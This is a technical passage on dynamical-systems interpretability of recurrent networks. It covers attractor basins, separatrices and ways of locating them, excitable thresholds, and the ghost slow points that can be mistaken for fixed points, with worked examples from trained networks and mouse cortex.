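The second comparison turns each network into a graph whose nodes are its fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network 100 times near each fixed point, recorded which fixed point it reached, and used the frequencies as edge weights. Stable points led only back to themselves, and unstable ones led to two or more nearby stable points. These graphs were much more similar across architectures than the geometry was. The paper's example of a typical network has eight stable points, plus saddles with one, two or three unstable directions.

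This is the right kind of similarity for a causal model built on basins, which uses only the basins' labels and the transitions between them, not their positions in state space. But the comparison needs graphs of equal size, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These networks made up less than 10% of the population, but they are the most likely to have extra or missing attractors. The researchers also counted very slow points as fixed points. The graphs' edges describe what happens after a small perturbation with the input off, but not the effect of an input pulse, which a flip-flop model must also predict.

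### Thresholds on the edges

Ceni, Ashwin and Livi put the inputs into the graph. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, the edges of their two-bit flip-flop graph are excitable connections, meaning that the network moves along one only after a sufficiently large push. The threshold of the edge from stable point pᵢ to stable point pⱼ is the distance from pᵢ to the basin of pⱼ:

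δ(pᵢ, pⱼ) = the smallest displacement from pᵢ that reaches the basin of pⱼ

Strictly, the threshold is the limit of such displacements, because the boundary belongs to neither basin. In the toy flip-flop, the threshold is 1 in both directions.

The threshold for switching between two stable points can differ by direction. Ceni and colleagues designed a two-neuron network that solves the two-bit task, with stable points near the four corners of a square. Moving from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) takes a displacement of 0.49, and going back takes 1.39. The diagonal jump from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which the task never requires, has a threshold of 1.42, only slightly above the 1.39 for a required transition. The network still avoids this jump because each input pulse pushes the state along one side of the square. Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second, input-driven threshold, never smaller than the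 first, based only on states that the task's inputs can reach from the starting stable point pᵢ.

They then applied the idea to trained networks of 500 units:

1. Find the stable points by minimising q.
2. Record how far, and in which direction, each pulse moves the state when it arrives near a given stable point.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of these jumps (three were enough) and lay a grid of test states around the stable point, 12 to a side.
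4. Switch the input off, run the network from every test state until it settles, and note the destination.
5. Take the distance to the nearest test state that ended at pⱼ as the estimated threshold for pⱼ.

Step 4 computes the basin label directly, even for states the network may never visit. The grid is coarse, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of directions, so the method is practical only if the pulses use few directions.

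An analysis that kept only the directions with the most variance would have captured every memory but missed how the network switched between them. All the stable points lay in a plane, and the network spent most of its time close to it, so the analysis would have made the network look two-dimensional. But the pulses made the network switch by pushing its state out of the plane.

One of the trained networks had a low mean squared error, around 0.001, but its graph had six stable points instead of the four the task required. At one of the two extra points, the output was (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the target (−1, −1), and a visible error occurred when the network moved there around step 13,200 of the test. Otherwise, the extra points substituted for the correct memories, and later inputs could easily move the network from them to the correct ones.

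Such a network has six basins for four memory values. Merging each extra basin with the one it stands in for would give a two-bit model that occasionally gets the outputs slightly wrong. A model that keeps all six values also predicts the errors, but its two extra states are useless for describing the task.

### State machines without basins

Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite automata from trained recurrent networks in the 1990s, long before fixed-point analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), likens today's search for circuits in large language models to this work. One standard method divided the state space into equal hypercubes and distinguished the automaton's states by which hypercube the network's activity fell in, without requiring knowledge of where the network would settle.

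In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tino, Horne and colleagues describe automaton states as clusters of activations but also give an exact definition. Two network states are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. They show that if a network exactly mimics a finite machine with no redundant states, the classes of equivalent states that the network can reach correspond one to one with the machine's states.

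Equivalence classes automatically satisfy the condition for an update rule. If two equivalent states receive the same input x, the resulting states are also equivalent, because any later sequence that distinguished them would, when preceded by x, distinguish the original two. Basin labels may not satisfy this condition, as the toy system's response to two kicks showed.

Basins are easier to compute than equivalence classes of states. Running the network once from a state, without input, shows which basin the state is in, but whether two states are equivalent depends on how the network responds to infinitely many input sequences.

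The older work used attractors of the dynamics under a fixed input. Tino and colleagues treat a network as a collection of dynamical systems, one for each input symbol. Where the machine has a loop, so that symbol x leaves it in state q, their trained networks had a stable fixed point of the dynamics with x held on. They also discuss networks that handle short strings correctly and fail on long ones. Extraction can still recover the correct machine from such a network, even though repeating x gradually moves the network's state out of the region that represents q. The extracted diagram then shows a loop that the network can follow only a limited number of times. Checking for an attractor under x would reveal this limit.

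A natural test of either kind of state would be an interchange intervention, which replaces one state with another that has the same label, gives both runs the same further inputs and compares the outputs. Neither the interchange experiments nor the flip-flop studies described above test the basin label itself. The interchange experiments, on an LSTM and on networks that memorise sequences, did not define any variable by its basin. The flip-flop studies compute basins, and Ceni and colleagues set states by hand, but none of these studies swaps two states with the same label and then sends another pulse.

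### Seven clusters and at most five stable points

In a flip-flop, the clusters of activity, the stable points and the memories mostly coincide. They do not in the networks that Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained to identify a user's intent from a sentence, such as a request to play music. The network reads the sentence word by word, and a linear readout chooses an intent from the network's last state.

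The first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents in almost equal numbers. The network's final states for the test sentences formed seven well-separated clusters, with a silhouette score between 0.72 and 0.83. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The clustering algorithm was set to find seven clusters, but a poor fit would have lowered the score. Each cluster also lay almost exactly in the direction that the readout uses for its intent.

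They then searched for fixed points with the input set to zero, from more than 25,000 starting states, and accepted any point with q below 10⁻⁸. The networks had far fewer stable points than intents:

| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

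If these are all the attractors, the basin label of the 16-unit GRU has three possible values. With seven equally common intents, a guess based on a three-valued label would be right for at most three sentences in seven, or 43%. With five values, the maximum is 71%. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues were aiming for networks with an accuracy above 93%. The final state must therefore carry information about the intent that the basin label lacks.

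This is possible because the network answers as soon as the sentence ends. Two final states can lie in separate clusters and get different answers, although both would drift to the same stable point if the network kept running. Zero input also means something different here. A flip-flop spends most of its time without input, so its resting dynamics do the remembering, but a sentence has no silences in which the network could settle. Anyone who counted the clusters and called them basins would have described these networks wrongly. (Some networks hold memories for a while with no stable point for each, a case for a later section.)

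The second dataset, ATIS, contains real questions about air travel, and almost 74% of them have the same intent, requesting flights. A GRU with 64 units reached 93.7% accuracy on the 16 intents in the analysis, but this overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the rare ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of an intent's sentences that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that intent that are correct, was 0.97 for flights and 0 for questions about meals, which had six training examples.

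The common intents still had their own clusters. Most of the rare ones merged into one dense region, and the silhouette score for meals was −0.21. Some failures came from the readout instead. Questions about flight numbers formed a reasonably distinct cluster (silhouette score 0.56), but the readout direction for that intent matched it poorly, and the F1 score was only 0.40. The cluster for questions about aircraft overlapped with others, but the readout direction pointed at its centre, and the F1 score was 0.71.

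The test set has only eight sentences about flight numbers and nine about aircraft, and nobody tried the simple intervention of changing a readout direction to see whether the score would recover. The analysis of ATIS also covers only clusters and readout directions. The unbalanced data clearly distorted the clusters, but it is unknown whether it also removed stable points or moved the boundaries between basins. The results on SNIPS are a reason not to infer such changes from the clusters alone.

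### Two end points in mouse cortex

Experimenters cannot switch off the input to a mouse's cortex and minimise q, but they can perturb its activity and track how it changes afterwards. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* argues that it is very hard to establish from recordings alone that an attractor arises from the dynamics of the observed network, and recommends combining large-scale recordings with perturbations. It cites the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal region involved in planning movements, as a region where researchers have done this for a point attractor.

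In the ALM experiments, a stimulus indicates which of two directions a mouse should move in, and the mouse has to remember the direction during a delay before it moves. Neurons in ALM stay active during the delay, in a pattern that depends on the coming movement. The experimenters recorded from inside and outside the cells and found that the population's activity moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. They also disturbed the activity briefly with optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. The end points were robust to these disturbances, but occasionally the activity went to the other end point, and the mouse then made the wrong movement.

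Two basins would produce this pattern. If ALM could hold any value between the two end points, a brief push should leave a lasting partial shift, because nothing would pull the activity back. The errors also tie the end points to what the animal does. The push was an intervention on the state of the network, whereas Sussillo and Barak's sweep acted only through an ordinary input. But the experimenters did not choose which basin the activity ended up in after a push, so some unrecorded difference between trials could have influenced both the switch and the wrong movement.

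The pull back towards an end point could also come partly from outside ALM. A later study of the region, *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning*, describes two point attractors whose basins are separated by a saddle, and proposes that input from the posterior parietal cortex affects how deep and how well separated the basins are. To explore this, the researchers trained recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of 807 ALM neurons from six mice, connected to 128 units representing an outside region. They perturbed the model for half a second after the stimulus ended and counted how often its decision switched. The results were consistent with the proposal.

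If that is right, ALM has no single set of basins. Input from the parietal cortex could shift the boundary between basins past a mouse's half-formed plan, as a constant input does to some states of the toy flip-flop. An experimenter who recorded only from ALM would then see two identical patterns of activity lead to different movements.

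## Separatrices and how they are located

A push changes a network's basin label if it carries the state across the separatrix, the boundary between two basins. The separatrix is usually the stable manifold of a saddle, meaning the set of all states that flow into the saddle. A state exactly on the separatrix never reaches an attractor. States slightly to either side pass near the saddle and then leave in opposite directions, towards different attractors.

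An unstable cycle can take the place of the saddle. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) built a two-variable system whose state circles the origin at a constant rate while its radius follows dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³. The radial equation is that of the toy flip-flop with its centre moved to r = 2. The circles at r = 1 and r = 3 are attracting, and the repelling circle at r = 2 is the separatrix. It contains no fixed points, so a fixed-point search would find nothing on the boundary.

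### One dimension fewer than the state space

To reach a saddle, a state must have no component along any direction in which the saddle repels. Each unstable direction therefore removes one dimension from the saddle's stable manifold, which has N − k dimensions in a network with N units and k unstable directions. Only a surface with N − 1 dimensions can divide the state space, just as a sheet can divide a room but a wire can't, so a saddle's stable manifold can separate two basins only if the saddle has exactly one unstable direction.

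Most of the saddles in Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network meet this condition. The two with four unstable directions do not, because their stable manifolds have only 996 dimensions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These manifolds can lie within a basin boundary but have too few dimensions to form one.

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, tested whether saddles lie on basin boundaries in a network of 81 neurons that stores patterns as stable fixed points. They took flat slices through the state space, ran the network from a grid of starting states on each slice, and coloured each state by the attractor it reached. In four slices, each passing through a different saddle with one unstable direction, the saddle lay on the border between colours. If both ways out of such a saddle led to the same attractor, its stable manifold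 would run through the interior of that attractor's basin instead of along a boundary. The test covers only four points on the boundaries.

### Why a set with no volume matters

A flip-flop has to cross the separatrix every time it changes its memory. An input that pushes the state almost to the separatrix, or just past it, leaves the state close to it, where it settles slowly. The separatrix therefore matters even though it is a surface with N − 1 dimensions, which has zero volume, so a state drawn at random has no chance of lying exactly on it.

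The solution of the toy system gives the delay. Since x²/(1 − x²) grows as e^(2t), the time from a starting value x₀ to |x| = 0.9 is

T(x₀) = ½ ln { (0.81/0.19) · (1 − x₀²)/x₀² } ≈ 0.73 + ln(1/|x₀|) for small x₀

The delay is about 1.3 time units when the state starts at 0.5, 5.3 when it starts at 0.01, and 7.6 when it starts at 0.001. Starting ten times closer to the boundary adds ln 10, or about 2.3 time units. Near a saddle whose unstable eigenvalue is λ, it adds 2.3/λ. In Sussillo and Barak's two-equation example, λ is about 0.37, so it adds 6.3 time units.

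The delay grows only logarithmically as the state gets closer to the separatrix, so the state must come very close for the delay to be very long. If starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only one in a thousand lies within 0.001 of the separatrix at zero. The slowdown matters when the next pulse or the readout comes before the state has moved away.

### Why fixed points don't reveal the boundary

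The speed function q is zero at a saddle, but it does not distinguish the rest of the separatrix from its surroundings, because the state moves at an ordinary speed there. Linearising at the saddle gives the separatrix's orientation at that point, but the separatrix may bend further away.

A pair of systems makes the gap plain. The first is the two-variable toy, dx/dt = x − x³ and dy/dt = −y, whose separatrix is the line x = 0. The second is

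dx/dt = v − v³ − 2y², dy/dt = −y, where v = x − y²

Both systems have stable points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle at (0, 0), and their Jacobians agree at all three points, so fixed-point analysis gives identical results. But in the second system, v = x − y² obeys dv/dt = v − v³, so the separatrix is the parabola x = y². A state starting at (0.5, 1) therefore converges to (1, 0) in the first system but to (−1, 0) in the second.

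### Bisection between attractors

The simplest way to find a point on the separatrix needs only a simulation that can start from any state:

1. Take two states, a and b, with different basin labels, such as two attractors.
2. Run the network from the midpoint, without input, until it settles.
3. If the midpoint has the same label as a, let it replace a. Otherwise let it replace b.
4. Repeat until a and b are as close as required.

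Twenty rounds shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original length. Each round halves the distance to the boundary, so the runs get longer, by about 0.69 time units per round in the toy system. (Cutting the runs short leaves a band of undecided states around the boundary.)

Bisection finds one point where a given line crosses the separatrix. If the line crosses it several times, the search misses the others, and if the line passes through a third basin, the search may end on a boundary with that basin instead. Mapping the whole surface point by point soon becomes impossible as the number of units grows. With 64 units, a grid of lines with ten positions along each of 63 directions would need 10⁶³ searches.

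### Koopman eigenfunctions

Dabholkar and Barak replace the list of points with a single function ψ of the network's state that is zero on the separatrix and grows along every trajectory that leaves it. They require the growth to be exponential:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), or equivalently ∇ψ(x) · f(x) = λψ(x)

Here f(x) is the velocity at state x and λ is a positive constant. A function with this property is a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. A trajectory on the separatrix of a saddle converges to the saddle, where a smooth ψ is finite. A nonzero ψ would grow exponentially along the trajectory and exceed any finite value, so ψ must be zero along the whole trajectory. At an attractor, ψ goes to infinity.

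For the toy system and λ = 1, the equation is ψ′(x)(x − x³) = ψ(x), which can be solved by hand. Dividing and splitting the fraction gives

ψ′/ψ = 1/(x − x³) = 1/x + 1/[2(1 − x)] − 1/[2(1 + x)]

and integrating gives

ln|ψ| = ln|x| − ½ ln|1 − x| − ½ ln|1 + x| + constant

So |ψ| is proportional to |x|/√|1 − x²|. Giving ψ the sign of x, which never changes along a trajectory, yields

ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|

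The function ψ is zero at the boundary and infinite at both attractors. Between the attractors, its square is the quantity x²/(1 − x²) used above, and the settling time for positive x₀ is ln[ψ(0.9)/ψ(x₀)].

No such formula exists for a typical trained network, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second, deep network to approximate ψ. Its loss is the average squared difference between the two sides of the eigenfunction equation over a sample of states. Setting ψ to zero everywhere would satisfy the equation perfectly. To remove any benefit from shrinking ψ, they divide this error by the same average computed with the two sides taken from different, randomly paired states.

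### The basin label is an eigenfunction too

The basin label B poses a subtler problem. Without input, it stays constant along every trajectory, so dB/dt = 0 = 0 · B. B is therefore a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero, as is any other function that takes one fixed value in each basin.

Multiplying two eigenfunctions gives another whose eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. A function that equals 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x has eigenvalue 0, so multiplying it by the toy model's ψ, which has eigenvalue 1, gives another eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. This product is zero throughout the left-hand basin. A deep network that learned this product could have a very low error and still be useless for locating the boundary, because half the state space would appear to be on the boundary.

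Dabholkar and Barak discourage such solutions by adding a penalty equal to the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance. The penalty is smallest when positive and negative values of ψ balance, so it favours functions that change sign between basins.

Having several memories makes the solution more ambiguous. For two independent toy flip-flops, x and y, the equation has a family of solutions A(x)^μ B(y)^(1−μ), where A and B are the eigenfunctions of the separate systems. At μ = 1 the solution does not depend on y and shows only the boundary for the first bit. Dabholkar and Barak therefore train several functions, each on states sampled around different separatrix points found by bisection, and take their geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of the functions is zero. When they trained several deep networks on a two-unit, two-bit flip-flop without these precautions, some of the functions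 vanished over whole basins and others showed only one of the two boundaries.

With these precautions, the method recovered the separatrices of a three-unit network that stores two bits. In an 11-variable model of gut bacteria, it matched the boundary that a grid of simulations had already located, at least in the plane the grid covered. In the system of circles, it found the unstable circle at r = 2.

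The hardest test was a 64-unit network trained on the one-bit flip-flop. Its separatrix is a 63-dimensional surface, which cannot be plotted, so Dabholkar and Barak drew random curves from one attractor to the other, each of which must cross the separatrix. They simulated the network from 100 states along each curve to find the true crossing, which closely matched the point where ψ changed sign. This supports the learned surface where the curves cross it, but the rest of the surface remains untested.

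The method has no guarantee that a small error in the equation means a small error in the position of the boundary. It also needs the velocity at arbitrary states, which a simulated network provides and a recording from a brain does not. The infinite values at the attractors are awkward for a deep network to fit, and UniReps' *Separatrix Locator* describes a remedy. It replaces the eigenfunction φ with φ/√(1 + φ²), which stays between −1 and 1 and obeys

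dψ/dt = λ(ψ − ψ³)

This is the toy flip-flop's equation, up to a change in the unit of time. In the toy system, the transformation returns x between the attractors. For a larger network with two basins and no input, a successful ψ reduces the whole state to the position of an equivalent one-variable flip-flop.

### The smallest push that flips the memory

Once ψ is known, it can guide the choice of interventions. Dabholkar and Barak searched the 64-unit network for the separatrix state nearest a given starting state by minimising |ψ(x)| plus a penalty on the squared distance from the start. The push to the state they found was smaller than the push needed to flip the network's memory along the straight line to the other attractor, and smaller than the pushes to the points where their random curves crossed the separatrix.

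The system with the parabola has the same property. From the attractor at (1, 0), a push straight at the other attractor reaches the boundary after a distance of 1. The nearest boundary points, (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), are only 0.87 away, about 55 degrees off the direct line. A push of 0.9 therefore flips the label if it is aimed at either of these points, but not if it is aimed at the other attractor.

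*Separatrix Locator* reports a similar result for a network of 668 units trained to reproduce neural activity in the mouse cortical region ALM. The smallest push found with ψ was smaller than pushes aimed at the target attractor or at random points on the separatrix. This prediction comes from a model of the cortex, and these studies don't report testing it in mice.

An experimenter who tests a memory only along the line between two attractors can overestimate how robust it is. A modest push intended to change something else may also flip the basin label. The smallest push that switches basins is the right choice for testing a proposed boundary, since slightly weaker and slightly stronger pushes should lead to different attractors. It is a poor way to set the basin label before a further experiment, because the next input can easily undo the change.

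The smallest perturbation also depends on how one measures size. Dabholkar and Barak's distance weights changes in all units equally. If a laser can reach only some of the neurons, the smallest push it can deliver to cross the separatrix may be longer and point in another direction.

### Tracing the surface in ReLU networks

For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, one can construct the separatrix directly. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting invariant manifolds in ReLU-based RNNs*, study networks of the form

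zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁) + h

where A is a diagonal matrix, W contains the connections between units and h is a constant. As long as the same units are positive, this update is linear. The state space therefore splits into regions, one for each pattern of positive and negative units, and the separatrix consists of pieces that join at the borders between regions. The algorithm works outwards from a saddle:

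1. Find the saddle with an existing search algorithm for fixed points and cycles.
2. In the saddle's own region, take the flat surface spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1.
3. Sample points on that surface and run them backwards in time into neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a flat or curved piece to the points that land in each new region.
5. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions appear or the algorithm reaches a set limit.

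Running backwards helps because small errors perpendicular to the surface shrink, whereas they would grow near the saddle in forward time. But each backward step requires knowing which region the previous state was in. The algorithm guesses a region, runs the result forward to check it, and tries other regions if the check fails. This works only if every state has exactly one predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this by adding a term to the training loss. Applying the term to 1% of the regions was enough to make almost the whole map invertible.

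Each surface is scored by checking whether points on it pass close to the saddle when the network runs forward, while random points do not. A perfect score is 1.

| Trained network | State variables | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator with two stable points | 2 | 0.97 |
| Two-choice decision task | 15 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system (a chaotic model of convection) | 3 | 0.78 |
| Voltage recordings from a cortical neuron | 25 | 0.76 |

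The surface also gives each attractor's distance from the separatrix. In the decision network, the two distances are about 0.34 and 0.32, so neither choice is much easier to dislodge. The network trained on the neuron has a stable resting state and a stable cycle of spikes. The resting state is about 1.2 from the separatrix, and the cycle, at its lowest point, is about 2.3 from it. This suggests that a small disturbance starts the spiking more easily than it stops it. However, this comparison relies on the surface with the lowest score of the four.

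The method finds a separatrix only if the first step has found its saddle. In the worst case, the number of regions doubles with each additional rectified unit, although trained networks seem to use relatively few regions. No finite set of flat and curved pieces can reproduce a fractal separatrix.

### Learning the boundary from labelled examples

If the equations are unknown but we can record where trajectories end, locating the boundary becomes a classification problem. Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021), in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, trained a network to predict the attractor from the starting state and placed the boundary where the predicted probability was close to 0.5.

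Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative learning of separatrices*, add a second stage. They run their classifier many times on each state, switching off a different random subset of the classifier's units each time, and measure the entropy of the averaged predictions. High entropy means the prediction is uncertain. They keep the 10% of states with the highest entropy and train a generative model to produce more states like them.

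Crabtree and colleagues tested the method on the Lorenz system, in a regime with two stable points, by comparing the results with a separatrix computed from the equations. The generative stage cut the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces from 3.05 to 1.58, and raised the share of the true surface that had a predicted point nearby from 96.7% to 99%. The largest error barely changed, from 20.9 to 20.6, which is roughly the distance between the two attractors (about 20). In the other two test systems, a chemical reactor and a fractal from Newton's method of finding roots, they compared the generated states only with the states the classifier was uncertain about. Those scores show that the second stage reproduced the first stage's output, but they don't test whether either stage found the boundary.

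A classifier can be unsure because a state is near a boundary or because it saw few examples in that area. Crabtree and colleagues list this ambiguity as a limitation, along with the tendency of the basin with more examples to expand into the other. Both problems would affect a classifier trained on ordinary runs of a flip-flop, since the flip-flop spends most of its time near its attractors. The percentile rule adds to the difficulty because it returns 10% of the states even if the sample contains no boundary.

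### Fractal boundaries

All these methods work best when the separatrix is smooth at a fine enough scale. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries, which show new folds at every magnification, should be common in typical dynamical systems. One cause is a trajectory that leaves a saddle and later returns to it. The saddle's stable and unstable manifolds then generally cross infinitely many times, which folds the separatrix over and over. Trained networks are not guaranteed to avoid this, but it can't happen in a system that always moves downhill, such as the toy flip-flop, because a trajectory cannot climb back to the saddle it left.

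Suppose we know each starting state only to within an error ε. Its label is uncertain if another state within that distance has a different one. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) defined an exponent α for how the uncertain fraction f shrinks as ε does:

f(ε) ∝ ε^α, with α = D − d

where D is the dimension of the state space and d that of the boundary. A smooth separatrix has d = D − 1, so α = 1 and halving ε halves the uncertain fraction. A fractal one has a larger d and an α below 1. With α = 0.1, halving the uncertain fraction takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the precision, and reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times.

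Researchers estimate α by measuring f at several values of ε and taking the slope of log f against log ε. *Edge of Chaos and Genesis of Turbulence* (2013) estimated f by drawing random starting states until 500 were uncertain, then dividing 500 by the total number drawn.

Basin boundaries can be fractal even in very small neural models. Lamb and Le (2025), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, joined two identical model neurons, neither of which is chaotic alone, with connections of unequal strength. The pair has one periodic attractor and one chaotic one. If the first neuron's voltage starts at 1 and both recovery variables start at 0, the pair reaches the periodic attractor when the second neuron's voltage starts at 0.98 and the chaotic one when it starts at 0.5. They found that the boundary between the two basins is fractal.

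The Lorenz system's basin boundary becomes fractal in places once a parameter r passes 13.9. Shena and colleagues' classifier was still 97% accurate at r = 16, but only about 88% accurate at r = 20, where its probabilities in the tangled areas were close to 0.5. Crabtree and colleagues also ran their Lorenz test at r = 20. Their 99% coverage does not imply that the basin labels there are right, because points can lie close to every fold of such a boundary without determining which side of a fold a state is on.

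The exponent α does not measure how much of the state space the tangled boundary occupies, which is one reason *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) supplements it with another measure. A small α matters little if the folds fill only a tiny region that the network never enters. For a flip-flop, the useful measurement would therefore start from the states its pulses leave it in and count how often a small displacement changes the label.

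## Slow points and ghost attractors

A network can stay near one state for a whole trial without having an attractor there. The toy flip-flop does this when its input is just above 0.385, the threshold at which its left stable point vanishes. With a constant input of 0.39, a state that starts at −1 takes about 31 time units to reach zero, compared with 1.36 for an input of 1. Most of the delay comes from a ghost, the short slow stretch around x = −0.577 where the stable point vanished.

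Ghosts occur even in the smallest gated networks. In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021) show that a GRU with a single unit has either one stable point or two, depending on its parameters. When the parameters are just short of the values that produce a second stable point, the state slows down near where that point would appear, then moves on to the only stable point.

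### Fixed points, slow points and ghosts

A search that minimises q, half the squared speed, ends where the gradient Jᵀf is zero, where f is the velocity and J the Jacobian. If f is zero, the state is a fixed point. Otherwise, f is a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue zero. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, call such a nonzero local minimum a slow point, and call it a ghost if all the other eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, so that sideways displacements from the flow die out. A ghost therefore draws nearby trajectories into one slow path, whereas a slow point without this sideways stability pushes most of them away.

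Sussillo and Barak use "slow point" more loosely, for any state where q is below a chosen cut-off. Marraffa and colleagues object that this cut-off is subjective. They re-examined a decision network known for its line of slow points and found that, with the sensory input off, the network was slow along this line because it was approaching an ordinary stable fixed point.

### How a stable point and a saddle vanish

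Sussillo and Barak give an example with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. When a is negative there are two solutions, a stable point at x₁ = ½ + √(−a) and a saddle at x₁ = ½ − √(−a). They meet at (½, ½) in a saddle-node bifurcation when a reaches zero. For positive a there are no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where both components of the velocity are −a/2. The Jacobian there has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its eigenvalues are 0 and −2, and trajectories converge onto the diagonal and move slowly along it.

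Dinc and colleagues show that the flow through any ghost reduces to one equation. Let κ be the displacement from the ghost in the direction of the flow. Sideways displacements soon die out, and expanding the velocity along the flow in powers of κ gives

dκ/dt = γ + βκ² + …

Here γ is the speed at the ghost. There is no linear term because f is a left eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. The coefficient β, which they assume is not zero, must be positive, or the ghost would be the fastest point on the path instead of the slowest. Dropping the higher terms and replacing κ with κ/β gives the normal form

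dκ/dt = r + κ², with r = γβ

When r is negative, there is a stable point at −√(−r) and an unstable one at +√(−r). They merge at r = 0 and are gone when r is positive. The time a state then takes to pass through the bottleneck is

∫ dκ/(r + κ²) = (1/√r) [arctan(κ/√r)]

The passage time from κ = −∞ to +∞ is π/√r. A state that starts at κ = 0 takes half as long. The infinite limits hardly matter when r is small. If r = 0.0001, the full passage takes 314 time units. The state spends 312 of these with κ between −1 and 1, and half the total time with κ between −0.01 and 0.01.

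Sussillo and Barak argue that linearising around slow points is useful, while Marraffa and colleagues call it invalid. At a ghost, a linear approximation correctly describes the sideways collapse but badly misjudges how long the passage takes, because it omits the quadratic term. Linearising at κ = 0 gives a constant speed of 0.0001, at which the state would take 10,000 time units to cover a distance of 1, but the state takes 156.

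### A stable memory that does not exist

With r = 0.0001, the speed at the bottleneck is 0.0001, so q is ½ × 0.0001² = 5 × 10⁻⁹. Sussillo and Barak used a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for their flip-flop, so they would not have mistaken the ghost for a fixed point. The fixed-point finder in canns, a Python library, has a default final threshold of 10⁻⁸, so it would accept the ghost as a fixed point. It also computes q from the distance the state moves in one update, so if each update covers 0.1 time units, the ghost's q falls a hundredfold, to 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

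A ghost can look like a stable fixed point or a saddle, depending on where the search stops. If the search stops once q is below 10⁻⁸, it can stop anywhere within about 0.0064 of the bottleneck. The eigenvalue along the slow path is 2κ, so a search that arrives from the left and stops at κ = −0.005 gives an eigenvalue of −0.01, and the ghost looks stable. If the search stops at κ = +0.005, the eigenvalue is +0.01 and the same ghost looks like a saddle.

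A given cut-off on q does not correspond to a given holding time, because q depends on the scale of the variables. The toy flip-flop has r = 0.0001 when its input is 0.00006 above the threshold, and Sussillo and Barak's example has the same r when a = 0.0004. Both hold a state for about 314 time units, but q is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ in the first and 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the second, so only the first would meet a cut-off of 10⁻⁸.

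The intent-detection study described earlier also accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸, so some of its stable points may be ghosts. Its networks would then have even fewer basins for their seven intents.

Simulation can mislead in the same way if it is too short. The table follows a state that starts at κ = −0.1, once with a ghost and once with a real stable point at −0.01:

| Time | Ghost (r = 0.0001) | Stable point (r = −0.0001) |
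|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.015 | −0.019 |
| 150 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| 300 | 0.24 | −0.010 |
| 500 | left the bottleneck at 304 | −0.010 |

In a 50-unit trial, the two runs end 0.004 apart, and both look as if they are settling. A 500-unit trial leaves no doubt.

### Telling a ghost from a fixed point

Tightening the tolerance is the test that takes the least computation to tell a true fixed point from a ghost. At a true fixed point, q keeps falling until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic, whereas at a ghost it levels off. In the normal form, a ghost with passage time T has q = π⁴/(2T⁴), so detecting a ghost that lasts ten times as long requires a tolerance ten thousand times tighter. Tolerances near 10⁻³⁰ require double-precision numbers, but the canns finder uses single precision by default.

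The way a search converges is also informative. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) studied searches for points where the gradient of a network's training loss is zero. These searches can stop where the squared gradient has a nonzero minimum, just as a search on q can stop at a ghost. In a linear network, where the true answers are known, a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ on the squared gradient gave accurate results, while a cut-off of 10⁻² gave badly wrong ones. Successful searches sped up sharply near the end, but no search on a non-linear network did so.

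Longer runs can test a candidate attractor, but each run rules out only ghosts that the state would have escaped before the run ended. A ghost with r = 10⁻⁶ would pass the 500-unit test, since a state at its centre takes 1,571 time units to escape. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to output the average of its last two input pulses, and it stored the two values on a sheet of slow points. Ordinary trials lasted about 30 seconds. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds, states that seemed fixed during a trial drifted across the sheet, which contained only two true fixed points.

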